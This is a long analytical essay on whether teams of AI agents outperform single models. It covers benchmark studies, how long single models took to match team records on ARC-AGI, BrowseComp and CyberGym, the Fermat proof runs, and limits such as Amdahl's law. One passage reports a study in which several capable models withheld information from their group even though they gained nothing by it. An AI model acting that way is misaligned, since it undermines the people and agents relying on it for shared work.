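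Gao and colleagues then compared results task by task. About 80% of the time, the team and the single agent both succeeded or both failed. When they replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash, there were more tasks that both could solve, while the number only the team could solve and the number only the single agent could solve stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that stronger models make teams less useful. But the team's lead is the number of tasks only it could solve minus the number only the single agent could solve, so if neither number changed, the lead didn't shrink between these two models.

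Teams stayed consistently ahead on AIME, a set of competition problems that was the hardest mathematics in the study. But they read 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many, so a single agent using as many tokens might have caught up.

More recent evidence comes from companies that use agents in their own work. In October 2026, Anthropic advised businesses to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent. In its comparisons at several companies, a single agent that loaded written skills when it needed them often did better than a team of subagents, and often cost less. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the advice, reports that one customer's agent ran about twice as fast as its earlier team. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and the evidence is less systematic than a benchmark.

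Some of what Anthropic describes sounds like models needing teams less as they improve. Companies often proposed a classifier to sort requests, a fixed series of reasoning steps and a lead agent on top, and were often told that most of this did "work the model no longer needed done for it". One clear set of instructions and four or five simple tools would have covered most of the need.

Other problems had little to do with the model's ability. Companies tended to give each department its own subagent. Each handoff lost details, the departments' instructions contradicted each other, and nobody measured the overall result. A single agent would have avoided these problems even two years ago, although an older model might not have managed all the tools. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context measurably hurts performance, when tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or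 when one agent struggles to choose among its tools.

### A prediction that failed

Starace tested this question directly by comparing three scaffolds on GAIA, after publicly registering the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The scaffolds were an ordinary single agent, the team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner that hands a written plan to an executor. The test used 53 easier GAIA questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each question.

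The table leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 1 | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 2 | Team minus single agent, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | +28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | +2 |

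On the easier questions, the strongest Claude model depended least on its scaffold, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, it gained the most from the team. Opus 4.7 scored 56% alone and 84% in the team, even though 56% is well above Kim and colleagues' threshold. The small gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could be chance, so a model's developer seems to have mattered more than its strength.

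Opus's 28-point gain probably overstates what the team's structure contributed. The software fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, and if the failed runs count as wrong answers, the team's gain falls to 14 points. The single agent also worked through a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool. On the harder questions, the single agent made 22 tool calls on average, compared with the team's 9. Some of the difference may be because a search takes one step where browsing takes several.

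Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, which removed much of what might have replaced the planner and the rater. The result shows that a strong model can still gain from a team when it can't reason at length, but not how much Opus would gain in normal use.

### Three reasons for a shrinking gain

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An older model solves 60 of them alone and 80 in a team, while a newer model solves 90 either way. The gain from using a team has fallen from 20 tasks to none, and at least three explanations fit these numbers.

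One possible reason is that the benchmark is nearly solved. If ten of 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, the highest possible score is 90, and no team could improve on it, however useful it would be elsewhere. This may explain some of the tiny gain on GSM8K, where Gemini scored 93.8% alone. Claude Opus 5.5 also had little room to improve in the Vals AI test. But a nearly solved benchmark can't explain a threshold at 45%.

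Another explanation is that coordination does more harm than good, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for discussion. Suppose the team corrects 60% of the single agent's wrong answers and spoils one in 15 of its right ones. If the older model alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, the team corrects 24 answers and spoils 4, a gain of 20. If the newer model alone gets 90 right, the team corrects 6 and spoils 6, so it gains nothing, although both rates are unchanged.

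A team can lose information that one of its agents already had. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a solver found the right answer to a mathematics problem, a summary left it out, and the solver gave a wrong answer in the next round. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats every handoff between agents as a point where information can be lost in this way. Larger teams also need more discussion. Kim and colleagues estimate that going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69, so each agent can do much less reasoning when the budget is fixed. Yubin Kim told VentureBeat that the resulting limit of three or four agents comes from current methods and is not permanent.

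Stronger models won't necessarily coordinate more efficiently. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

The remaining explanation is absorption. The older team may have done better because one agent checked the others' work, and the newer model may have learned to check its own. It would then make few of the mistakes that the checker used to catch, so a separate checker would add nothing. Only this explanation supports the preview argument. The closest evidence for it is Anthropic's remark about unnecessary structure, because the benchmark studies compare finished models and the researchers don't know what those models were trained on. Absorption also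 doesn't have to shrink the gain from using a team. In Feng and colleagues' training loop, the team improved more than its members did.

A better experiment would use new, harder tasks of the same kind, chosen so that the newer model again solves about 60% alone. The team and the single agent would have equal budgets, and the researchers would count how many answers the team corrected and how many it spoiled on both the old and the new tasks. If the explanations applied one at a time, the results would look like this:

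| Explanation | Old tasks, newer model | Harder tasks, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark nearly solved | Few answers corrected or spoiled | The gain returns |
| Coordination costs more than it brings | About as many spoiled as corrected | The gain returns, because there are more errors to correct |
| Absorption | Few answers corrected or spoiled | The gain stays small, with few answers corrected |

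The researchers would need to choose the harder tasks using one set of single-agent runs and measure the gain using another. Otherwise, they would tend to pick tasks on which the single agent had been unlucky, and the team would look better than it was. They would also need many more than 20 tasks. If the team corrected 24% of the answers and spoiled 4%, as in the example, the 95% interval around its 20-point gain would be about ±21 points with 20 tasks and about ±6 with 300.

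A small gain on the harder tasks would not fully prove absorption, because those tasks might need something this team never provided. A developer could train one model on the team's work and a control model without it, then check whether the team helps the first model less. Outside researchers usually can't do this, but they can run the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. If the team helps only when reasoning is off, the model's own reasoning probably replaces what the team provides. Starace has already run the half of this experiment with reasoning off.

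## How long single models took to match earlier teams

The third and fourth premises of the preview argument are that developers soon move a team's advantage into one model, and that a team's score now is therefore roughly what a single model will score one generation later. Dated records can test these premises because they show when each score first became possible, which running an old team design on a new model does not. However, few of the well-known records involve a real team.

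### Measuring a lag

A forecaster records a team's score on a test, along with the date, cost and setup, then finds the first later result in which a single model equals or beats that score on the same test. The lag is the time between the two results.

In January 2026, a swarm of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 agents scored 78.4% on the web-search test BrowseComp. Kimi K2.6 scored 83.2% working alone in April, a lag of about three months. The lag could have been shorter, because K2.6 beat the swarm by nearly 5 points and a partly trained version may have matched the swarm some weeks earlier.

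When lags are this short, the choice of date matters. Anthropic's first Fermat team worked in August 2026, but the company published the proof in September. Outsiders seldom know when a developer ran a test, so it is more practical to use publication dates for both results.

The record should include cost because the later model may have cost more to run than the team. If so, its matching score isn't evidence that the ability is getting cheaper.

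Single models have not yet matched some team results, and leaving those results out makes lags look too short. Suppose single models matched three teams after 2, 3 and 4 months, and a fourth team is still ahead after 18. The three known lags average 3 months, but all four average at least 6.75. The median of all four is 3.5 months however long the fourth team stays ahead, so it is safer to report than the average.

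### What can distort a lag

A result reported under one model's name may come from several copies of the model, as with Grok 4 Heavy. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, expected developers to move the scaffolds that others had built around their models "behind the API", where customers can't see them. The product would then perform better, but not necessarily because the model's weights had improved.

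Leaked test items also distort the lags, usually making them too short, because the single model comes later and its developer has had more time to collect the items, published solutions and even the team's own output. ARC Prize gave puzzles to Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used the colour that ARC assigns to each number. The organisation took this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, though it couldn't tell whether Google had done this on purpose.

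The later model may also think for longer. On one ARC puzzle that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. If a single model matches an earlier team with a run as long as Deep Think's, the lag between them might partly reflect how much the developer was willing to spend.

The choice of cases is the hardest problem to correct. The cases below are famous ones with known outcomes, so they probably make lags look shorter than they usually are. People remember a record when something breaks it, and they rarely give a single agent a project that took a team of agents two weeks. A fair test would pick the team results first, then check whether and when a single model matched each one.

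### ARC-AGI: from 8,000 programs to one model

An ARC-AGI puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the one rule that all the pairs follow and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition.

In June 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, his software ran each program on the example pairs and kept the ones that got every example right. A majority vote among these programs then chose up to three answers to submit. Repeated attempts help most when there is a good way to check them, and the examples provided one.

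The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles. Sampling was only part of the reason, as these results show:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, plus revision of the 12 most promising programs | about 8,000 | 50% |

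Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Greenblatt estimated that, at that rate, reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his first. To match his result, a single model therefore had to make up for six days of his engineering as well as thousands of attempts.

This was repeated sampling inside a scaffold, with no agents dividing the work. The revision step passed a program's output to a new call, but each call only tried to repair one program.

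The 50% is also the wrong score to match, because it comes from public puzzles that anyone can read. On the public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles, a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's report on its tests of OpenAI's o1. Jeremy Berman then took first place with an evolutionary version of the same idea, which he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*.

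In December 2024, six months after Greenblatt's post, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the hidden puzzles at roughly $20 per puzzle. The preview answered each puzzle six times and combined the answers, and OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles. The ordinary version of o3, released in April 2025, scored 53% at medium effort. If only the ordinary version counts as a single model, the lag was ten months rather than six.

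Greenblatt had made a version of the preview argument himself. He wanted the competition to allow more computation because that would give advance warning. He wrote that if a method can do a task at ten times the cost of a person, it will probably cost far less within a few years, or sooner. Even by the stricter count, this happened in less than a few years.

Single models caught up faster on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a scaffold by the company Poetiq that drafts a solution, checks it against the examples and refines it. The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also reached 54% within about a week, but products of that kind may run several copies of the model at once, so it may not count as a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example. It scored about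 69% in February 2026, two months after Poetiq's result.

Opus 4.6 also shows how a model can catch up with a scaffold without learning from it. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% alone, and Poetiq reported about 54% for the same model inside its scaffold. If that figure is right, the scaffold added about 16 points, while Opus 4.6 gained about 31. The new model would then have closed 190% of the gap, with nearly half of its gain above the scaffold's score. There is also no sign that Anthropic trained on Poetiq's output.

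### An open case: ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. A model needs many turns to do this, so its score depends on what it can remember from one turn to the next.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November 2026, in a run that used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the test's organisers, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

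The organisers explained the difference in September, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and summarises the earlier part of a long session. These were the results for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, at four of its six effort settings:

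| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted runs cost less at every setting, so extra spending doesn't explain their higher scores. On the games Astra solved in both setups, they used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the same things again.

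OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the adapted setup changes two settings to better match real use and that the changes don't target this test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* interpreted the gap between the scores less favorably, as its title suggests. The standard setup gives all developers' models the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a customer could get from this model.

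This case is unresolved because the date of a match depends on the setup. Neither setup involved a team, and Astra worked as one agent throughout. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. Models on the adapted setup were already at that level in September 2026. On the standard setup, none had reached it by late November, when the best score Mowshowitz reported was 79%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

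Mixing scores from the two setups can make progress look much faster than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July on the official setup, which The Decoder reports discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% less than two months later. A forecaster who took both numbers from that list would calculate a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the official setup was about 55.

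### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad seems a natural case because using separate solver and checker calls made a large difference there. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 31% of the points in an independent evaluation that picked its best answers from 32 attempts. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model write proofs, check them in separate calls and revise them until the checker found no more mistakes. This pipeline solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

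However, the pipeline, which was built on a public model, appeared in the same week that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced unreleased systems that had also solved five problems. The timing therefore doesn't show single models lagging behind teams. Google DeepMind's system was a version of Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, so it wasn't clearly a single model either.

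A later candidate was DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the problems in November 2025. DeepSeek had trained it both to write proofs and to find faults in them, which is close to absorbing a separate checker into the model. But it still generated and checked many proofs for the hardest problems, so the four months measure how long it took to put both roles into one set of weights, not how long it took to do without the pipeline. The problems and their solutions had also been public for four months by then.

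### Microsoft's hundred agents

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities. For each one, an agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before it was fixed, and has to show that the flaw is real. On 12 May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reported a score of 88.45% for MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. The next entry on the leaderboard had 83.1%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, identifies that entry as Anthropic's Mythos, from April.

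MDASH is a real team, but its 5-point lead doesn't measure the value of teamwork. The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* calls the comparison misleading because a single model would probably also score higher in a similar harness. Microsoft didn't name the models behind this result, so outsiders can't compare the team with those models working alone.

Microsoft's lead was also small compared with how fast single models were improving. When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best single model scored 17.9%. Ten months later, Mythos scored 83.1%, an average gain of about 6.5 points a month. At that pace, a single model would have closed the gap in less than a month.

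It is hard to establish whether a single model matched the earlier team. depthfirst reports that several companies now claim scores above 90%, but it doesn't say which of them ran a model alone. It also argues that small differences above 90% mean little, because some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark's software or from mismatched descriptions.

Microsoft's team also improved, reaching 96.55% by early June, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* later reported 96% with a new specialised model, at half the cost of the previous best combination. The 96% is the benchmark's "any crash" score, which presumably also counts crashes from flaws other than the described one, so it may not be comparable with the original 88.45%.

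### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

The Fermat proof is a much larger job than any of these, and Anthropic's agents did it twice within a few months. The task was to rewrite a known proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof has to include the obvious-seeming steps that proofs written for people skip. It also has to build up the centuries of earlier results that the proof relies on, because only a small part of mathematics has already been put into Lean.

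Agents failed at this at first. According to Anthropic, they had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts produced only about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

The project succeeded after a move to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, by then a researcher at Anthropic, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of mathematical statements, linking each one to the smaller statements that would prove it. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, or split a hard one into parts for other agents. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so many agents can work at once, and Lean doesn't have to recheck everything that uses a proof when that proof changes. The platform also describes each theorem in plain language, so agents can search for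 theorems and "reuse existing results rather than reprove them" (Columbia's DAPLab, 2026).

Peng also gave occasional short directions, for example that one definition "sounds high priority" or that the agents should finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. Dozens of agents then completed the proof in 11 days.

For the second run, Martin and colleagues removed the platform and the researcher's steering. They ran one lead agent and 999 helpers, each with its own virtual machine, a file editor, Lean and a branch of a shared code repository. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in an ordinary SQL database instead of Prove2Me's graph.

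| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Where the agents kept track of the work | Prove2Me | SQL database and code repository |
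| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from Peng | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The second team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens, but it had a considerable head start. Its prompt listed 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. It also had the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Those lemmas are a small fraction of the 29,500 theorems in the first proof, but they could have saved a lot of work if a few of them were among the hardest parts.

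The milestones matter at least as much. In the first run, Peng told the agents which big pieces to finish next, and the second team's list of 59 milestones contained much of the same information. The second team needed no human direction once it had started, but people had already decided what its large steps would be.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model. Fable 5.2 was only slightly newer than the model used in the first run, and much of the change was in the equipment. When the researchers tried teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own machine made 1,000 agents possible. Separating the two causes would require running the older model with the newer setup.

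The model no longer needed a platform built for mathematics, but it still needed a place to store the project's state. It also still needed a team, which was many times larger than before. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that only the hand-written scaffolding will disappear. Nobody appears to have matched either run with a single agent. The average agent in the second run wrote about 2 million tokens in 28.7 hours. At that pace, a single agent would take more than three years to write the run's 2 billion tokens.

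### What the lags have in common

The table lists these cases and a second result from Moonshot AI, whose K2.6 swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp in April 2026. Claude Fable 5, which appeared on ARC Prize's list in June, scored 87.4% on the same benchmark in OpenAI's comparison of models. Costs are per puzzle unless otherwise noted, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Earlier result | Type | Cost | First single-model match | Lag |
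|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 43%, mid-2024 | Repeated sampling | 2,048 programs | o3 preview, about 76%, December 2024, about $20; released o3, 53%, April 2025 | 6 months, or 10 without combined answers |
| ARC-AGI-2, 54%, December 2025 | Scaffold | $31 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54%, December 2025; Claude Opus 4.6, about 69%, February 2026 | 1 week, or 2 months without possible parallel runs |
| Olympiad, 5 of 6 problems, July 2025 | Solver and checker calls | — | No clear match | — |
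| BrowseComp, 78.4%, January 2026 | Team | — | Kimi K2.6, 83.2%, April 2026 | 3 months |
| BrowseComp, 86.3%, April 2026 | Team | — | Claude Fable 5, 87.4%, June 2026 | 2 months |
| CyberGym, 88.45%, May 2026 | Team | — | Claims above 90%, but possibly not from single models | Unknown |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Team | About 6 billion output tokens in all | None reported | More than 2 months so far |

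Where there is a clear match, a single model reached the earlier result within a year, and since late 2025 within about three months. That is roughly the time between model releases, so the fourth premise's timing is about right for puzzles and web searches. But only two of the measured lags involve a real team, and both come from one developer's swarms on one benchmark. The second of these lags is also valid only if Fable 5 worked alone, which the comparison table doesn't make clear.

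Short lags don't show that anyone absorbed a team's work. If single models gain *g* points a month for whatever reason, they will cover a team's lead in about

(*T* − *S*) / *g*

months, even if no developer has ever looked at the team. Kimi K2.5's swarm led the best single-agent setup by 3.5 points. The single agent then gained 8.3 points in about three months, or 2.8 a month, so its general rate of improvement was enough to cover the lead in five or six weeks. A small lead in a fast-moving field will always have a short lag.

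The third premise needs different evidence. If developers were training a team's advantage into their single models, those models should improve faster on a test after a team sets a record on it than they did before, and faster than on similar tests where no team has set a record. None of these cases includes those comparisons. Moonshot AI is the most likely to have done such training because it built both the swarm and the later single model, but the swarm's lead was small enough that ordinary progress could explain why the later model matched it.

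## Team advantages that one model may not be able to take over

Nobody has reported a single agent matching either Fermat proof. Ordinary progress may eventually produce one that does, but the preview argument also faces an objection in principle. Training changes a model's weights, which determine what the model writes next but not how many copies of it run at once, how much text those copies hold between them, or which files their owners let them open. When a team's lead comes from one of these, training one model leaves the lead in place, and the argument's fourth premise gives the wrong forecast.

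### Elapsed time

A single agent writes its tokens in sequence, while the agents in a team write at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the most time that a team can save this way. Let *p* be the fraction of a job that agents can do in parallel, and *n* the number of agents who share it equally. The rest of the job, 1 − *p*, has to happen in sequence. The team then needs (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n* of the time that one agent would need, so

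speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can be split among agents, 1,000 agents take 0.1 + 0.0009 of the time one agent would, so they finish about 9.9 times as fast.

| Divisible share of the job | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel, going from ten agents to 1,000 less than doubles the team's speed. According to the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, Gene Amdahl presented this law in 1967 in a short paper that defended computers with a single processor.

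Real teams usually gain less speed than the formula predicts because their work doesn't divide evenly. The heat-pump team divided nearly all of its work, but finished only about 2.3 times as fast as one agent would have, because the searches on France took longer than the rest. An even split would have made it 2.8 times as fast.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the law holds for agents. A distributed system is a group of computers that exchange messages while working on one job. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, but the results below are from the March preprint. The researchers predicted that teams would gain more speed on jobs with more independent parts. They also predicted that slow members would delay teams more when work was assigned, and that teams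 would spend more effort on messages and conflicts when members chose their own work.

Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or drew a picture in code. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, 10 formed a chain; and in the serial version, 16 depended on each other. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. In the second, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and sent each other messages.

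Speed-ups followed the predicted order, with the parallel jobs gaining most and the serial ones almost nothing. Even on the parallel jobs, the typical speed-up was 2.19, while the law allows 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell clearly short of the law's limit, but Claude did not. The two ways of assigning work compared as follows:

| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
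|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's delay | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work, or started a subtask before the work it depended on existed. Self-organised teams did lose less time to slow members than teams with assigned work, because a fast agent could pick up whatever remained. Teams could also waste tokens. On serial jobs with assigned work, they used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

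These jobs were small enough for one agent to finish, and delays of two seconds would hardly matter in a project that takes days. The study is good evidence that dependencies limit a team's speed, but weaker evidence about self-organised teams in general, because a better way to claim work may remove many of the conflicts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) describes a system without a lead agent, in which agents take tasks from a queue and publish findings for all the others to see. On coding tasks, it ran up to 2.49 times as fast as the software it was built on and scored up to 17.5 points higher than the strongest alternative.

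Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size, and Mieczkowski and colleagues mention Gustafson's law, which covers jobs that grow with the team. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its time on work that only one agent can do at a time, and all its agents work in parallel for the rest. In that time, 1,000 agents do 0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 900 times as much work as one. A security audit can grow like this, since there is nearly always more code to search. A single proof is harder to expand usefully, unless it needs many separate lemmas.

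The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how many extra tokens this speed requires, in a post that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 475*. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member used half as many as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. More generally, multiplying the number of agents by *n* is equivalent to giving one agent *n*^*λ* times as many tokens, where *λ* is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If this pattern held for 1,000 agents, they would perform as well as one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens, at 1,000 times the cost.

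On these figures, a single agent is better value for a user who can wait, but no amount of spending on it will deliver the result by tomorrow unless the agent itself gets faster.

### Text that no single context can hold

Ord's curves mostly stop before an agent fills its context. In a later comment, he says GPT-5.6 Sol has a context of 1 million tokens, and he expects that an agent reasoning for much longer than that would have to compress its own history and would gain less from each further token. A team might then be competitive on cost as well as speed. But he adds that ten agents with 900,000 tokens each can't read all of each other's work either, so they also depend on compressed summaries. He thinks teams may have a real advantage here, but that it is hard to pin down.

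The advantage seems clearest when the agents don't need to know much about what the others have read. Suppose an agent reads *N* tokens of code in portions of *c* tokens, and its software resends everything read so far with each new portion. The agent processes *c* + 2*c* + … + *N* tokens, which is about *N*²/(2*c*). If *k* agents each read an equal share of the code, each processes about (*N*/*k*)²/(2*c*) tokens, so the team processes about 1/*k* as many tokens as the single agent.

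Doubleword's *Agent Swarm*, the company's page about its own product, describes an audit of 2.4 million tokens of code. The company projected that one agent with a long context would process about 300 million tokens. Its team, including an agent that challenged each finding, used 5.6 million. Only the team's figure was measured, and the comparison doesn't show which method would find more flaws. A team can also process more tokens than one agent when its members need the same material. In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5's subagents together reread about four times as much text as the single agent, because each needed to know about the same application.

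A single agent can recover some of this advantage by clearing its context, as Kimi K2.5 did on web searches. It can keep notes, but they have to leave out some details, and the agent can't always predict which ones it will need 50 files later. A team's messages leave out details too, but the team can go back and ask the subagent that read the file.

### Private information and tools

Suppose two companies want to check whether their products would work together, but neither will show the other its designs. Each company can have an agent read its own designs and exchange only the necessary measurements with the other agent. No amount of training would let one model do this alone, because it would still need permission to read both companies' designs.

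Information held by different owners gives a team an advantage only while those owners refuse to pool it. In Anthropic's experiment with hidden facts, a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, while most groups of four did worse than chance. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) explains that choosing correctly is hard for a group because the few agents with the decisive facts have to insist on them, and the others have to trust those agents over an apparent consensus. If the owners agree to share, a single agent is probably the better choice.

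Tools are easier to move to a single agent, because a developer can usually give it every tool the team had, although agents get worse at choosing among them as the list grows. An agent can also start programs on many machines at once, but it has to read their results one after another.

### Independent checks and different training

A second agent can catch both slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and mistakes that come from something false the first agent learned in training. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, 4 because of slips and 6 because of false things it learned. A fresh copy of the model could catch most of the slips, since it starts without the reasoning that led to them, but it would probably accept the other 6 because it learned the same false things. A single model trained to check its work could also catch many of the slips, so a team of copies would have only a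 small advantage left.

Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than it looks. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a PNAS study in which randomly paired copies of a model each picked a word and earned a reward if they picked the same one. Groups of copies with no individual preference reliably settled on one particular word, and some groups even chose the word their members disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. A large majority can therefore come from the way agents interact, with little independent judgement behind it. The experiment doesn't show how often copies agree on something false, because a choice of words has no right answer.

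Trammell makes the same point about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In his example, one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. Copies of today's models share their biases so much that he calls it a severe limitation. He expects developers to fix this eventually by training the copies differently, and thinks AI teams could then become more varied than human ones.

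Models trained on different data already offer some of that variety, but combining their answers can lose good ideas. When Azhar, Warren and a colleague blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model remained.

Checking can still help copies of one model on hard problems. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A system that deliberately explored different approaches, and had a team check each promising answer, solved 18 (78%). The gain is large for such a recent model, but the sample is small, and these figures don't show how many tokens each system used.

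### Do more agents bring more ability?

In October 2026, two essays published a week apart took nearly opposite views of large teams. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. He extrapolates these trends from 100 agents to a billion and concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He says the data are limited and he will revise his view as more arrive.

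The premise about present experiments is mostly sound. Amdahl's law predicts shrinking gains in speed, and under Ord's estimate, each new agent also adds less than the one before. But a return of 3 to 5 times for ten times the agents isn't negligible. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, which would have made an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at an accelerating rate) less likely.

Ord and Naam can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points each time it gets ten times as many tokens. With *λ* at 0.6, ten agents would score 3 points higher than one, and 1,000 agents would score 9 points higher. The agents use their tokens fairly well, but extra tokens raise the score only a little, whether one model or a team uses them.

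According to another of Naam's figures, OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The gap suggests a steep drop in returns but doesn't establish one, because experiments also need chips and time, and the figure doesn't show whether the experiments got better.

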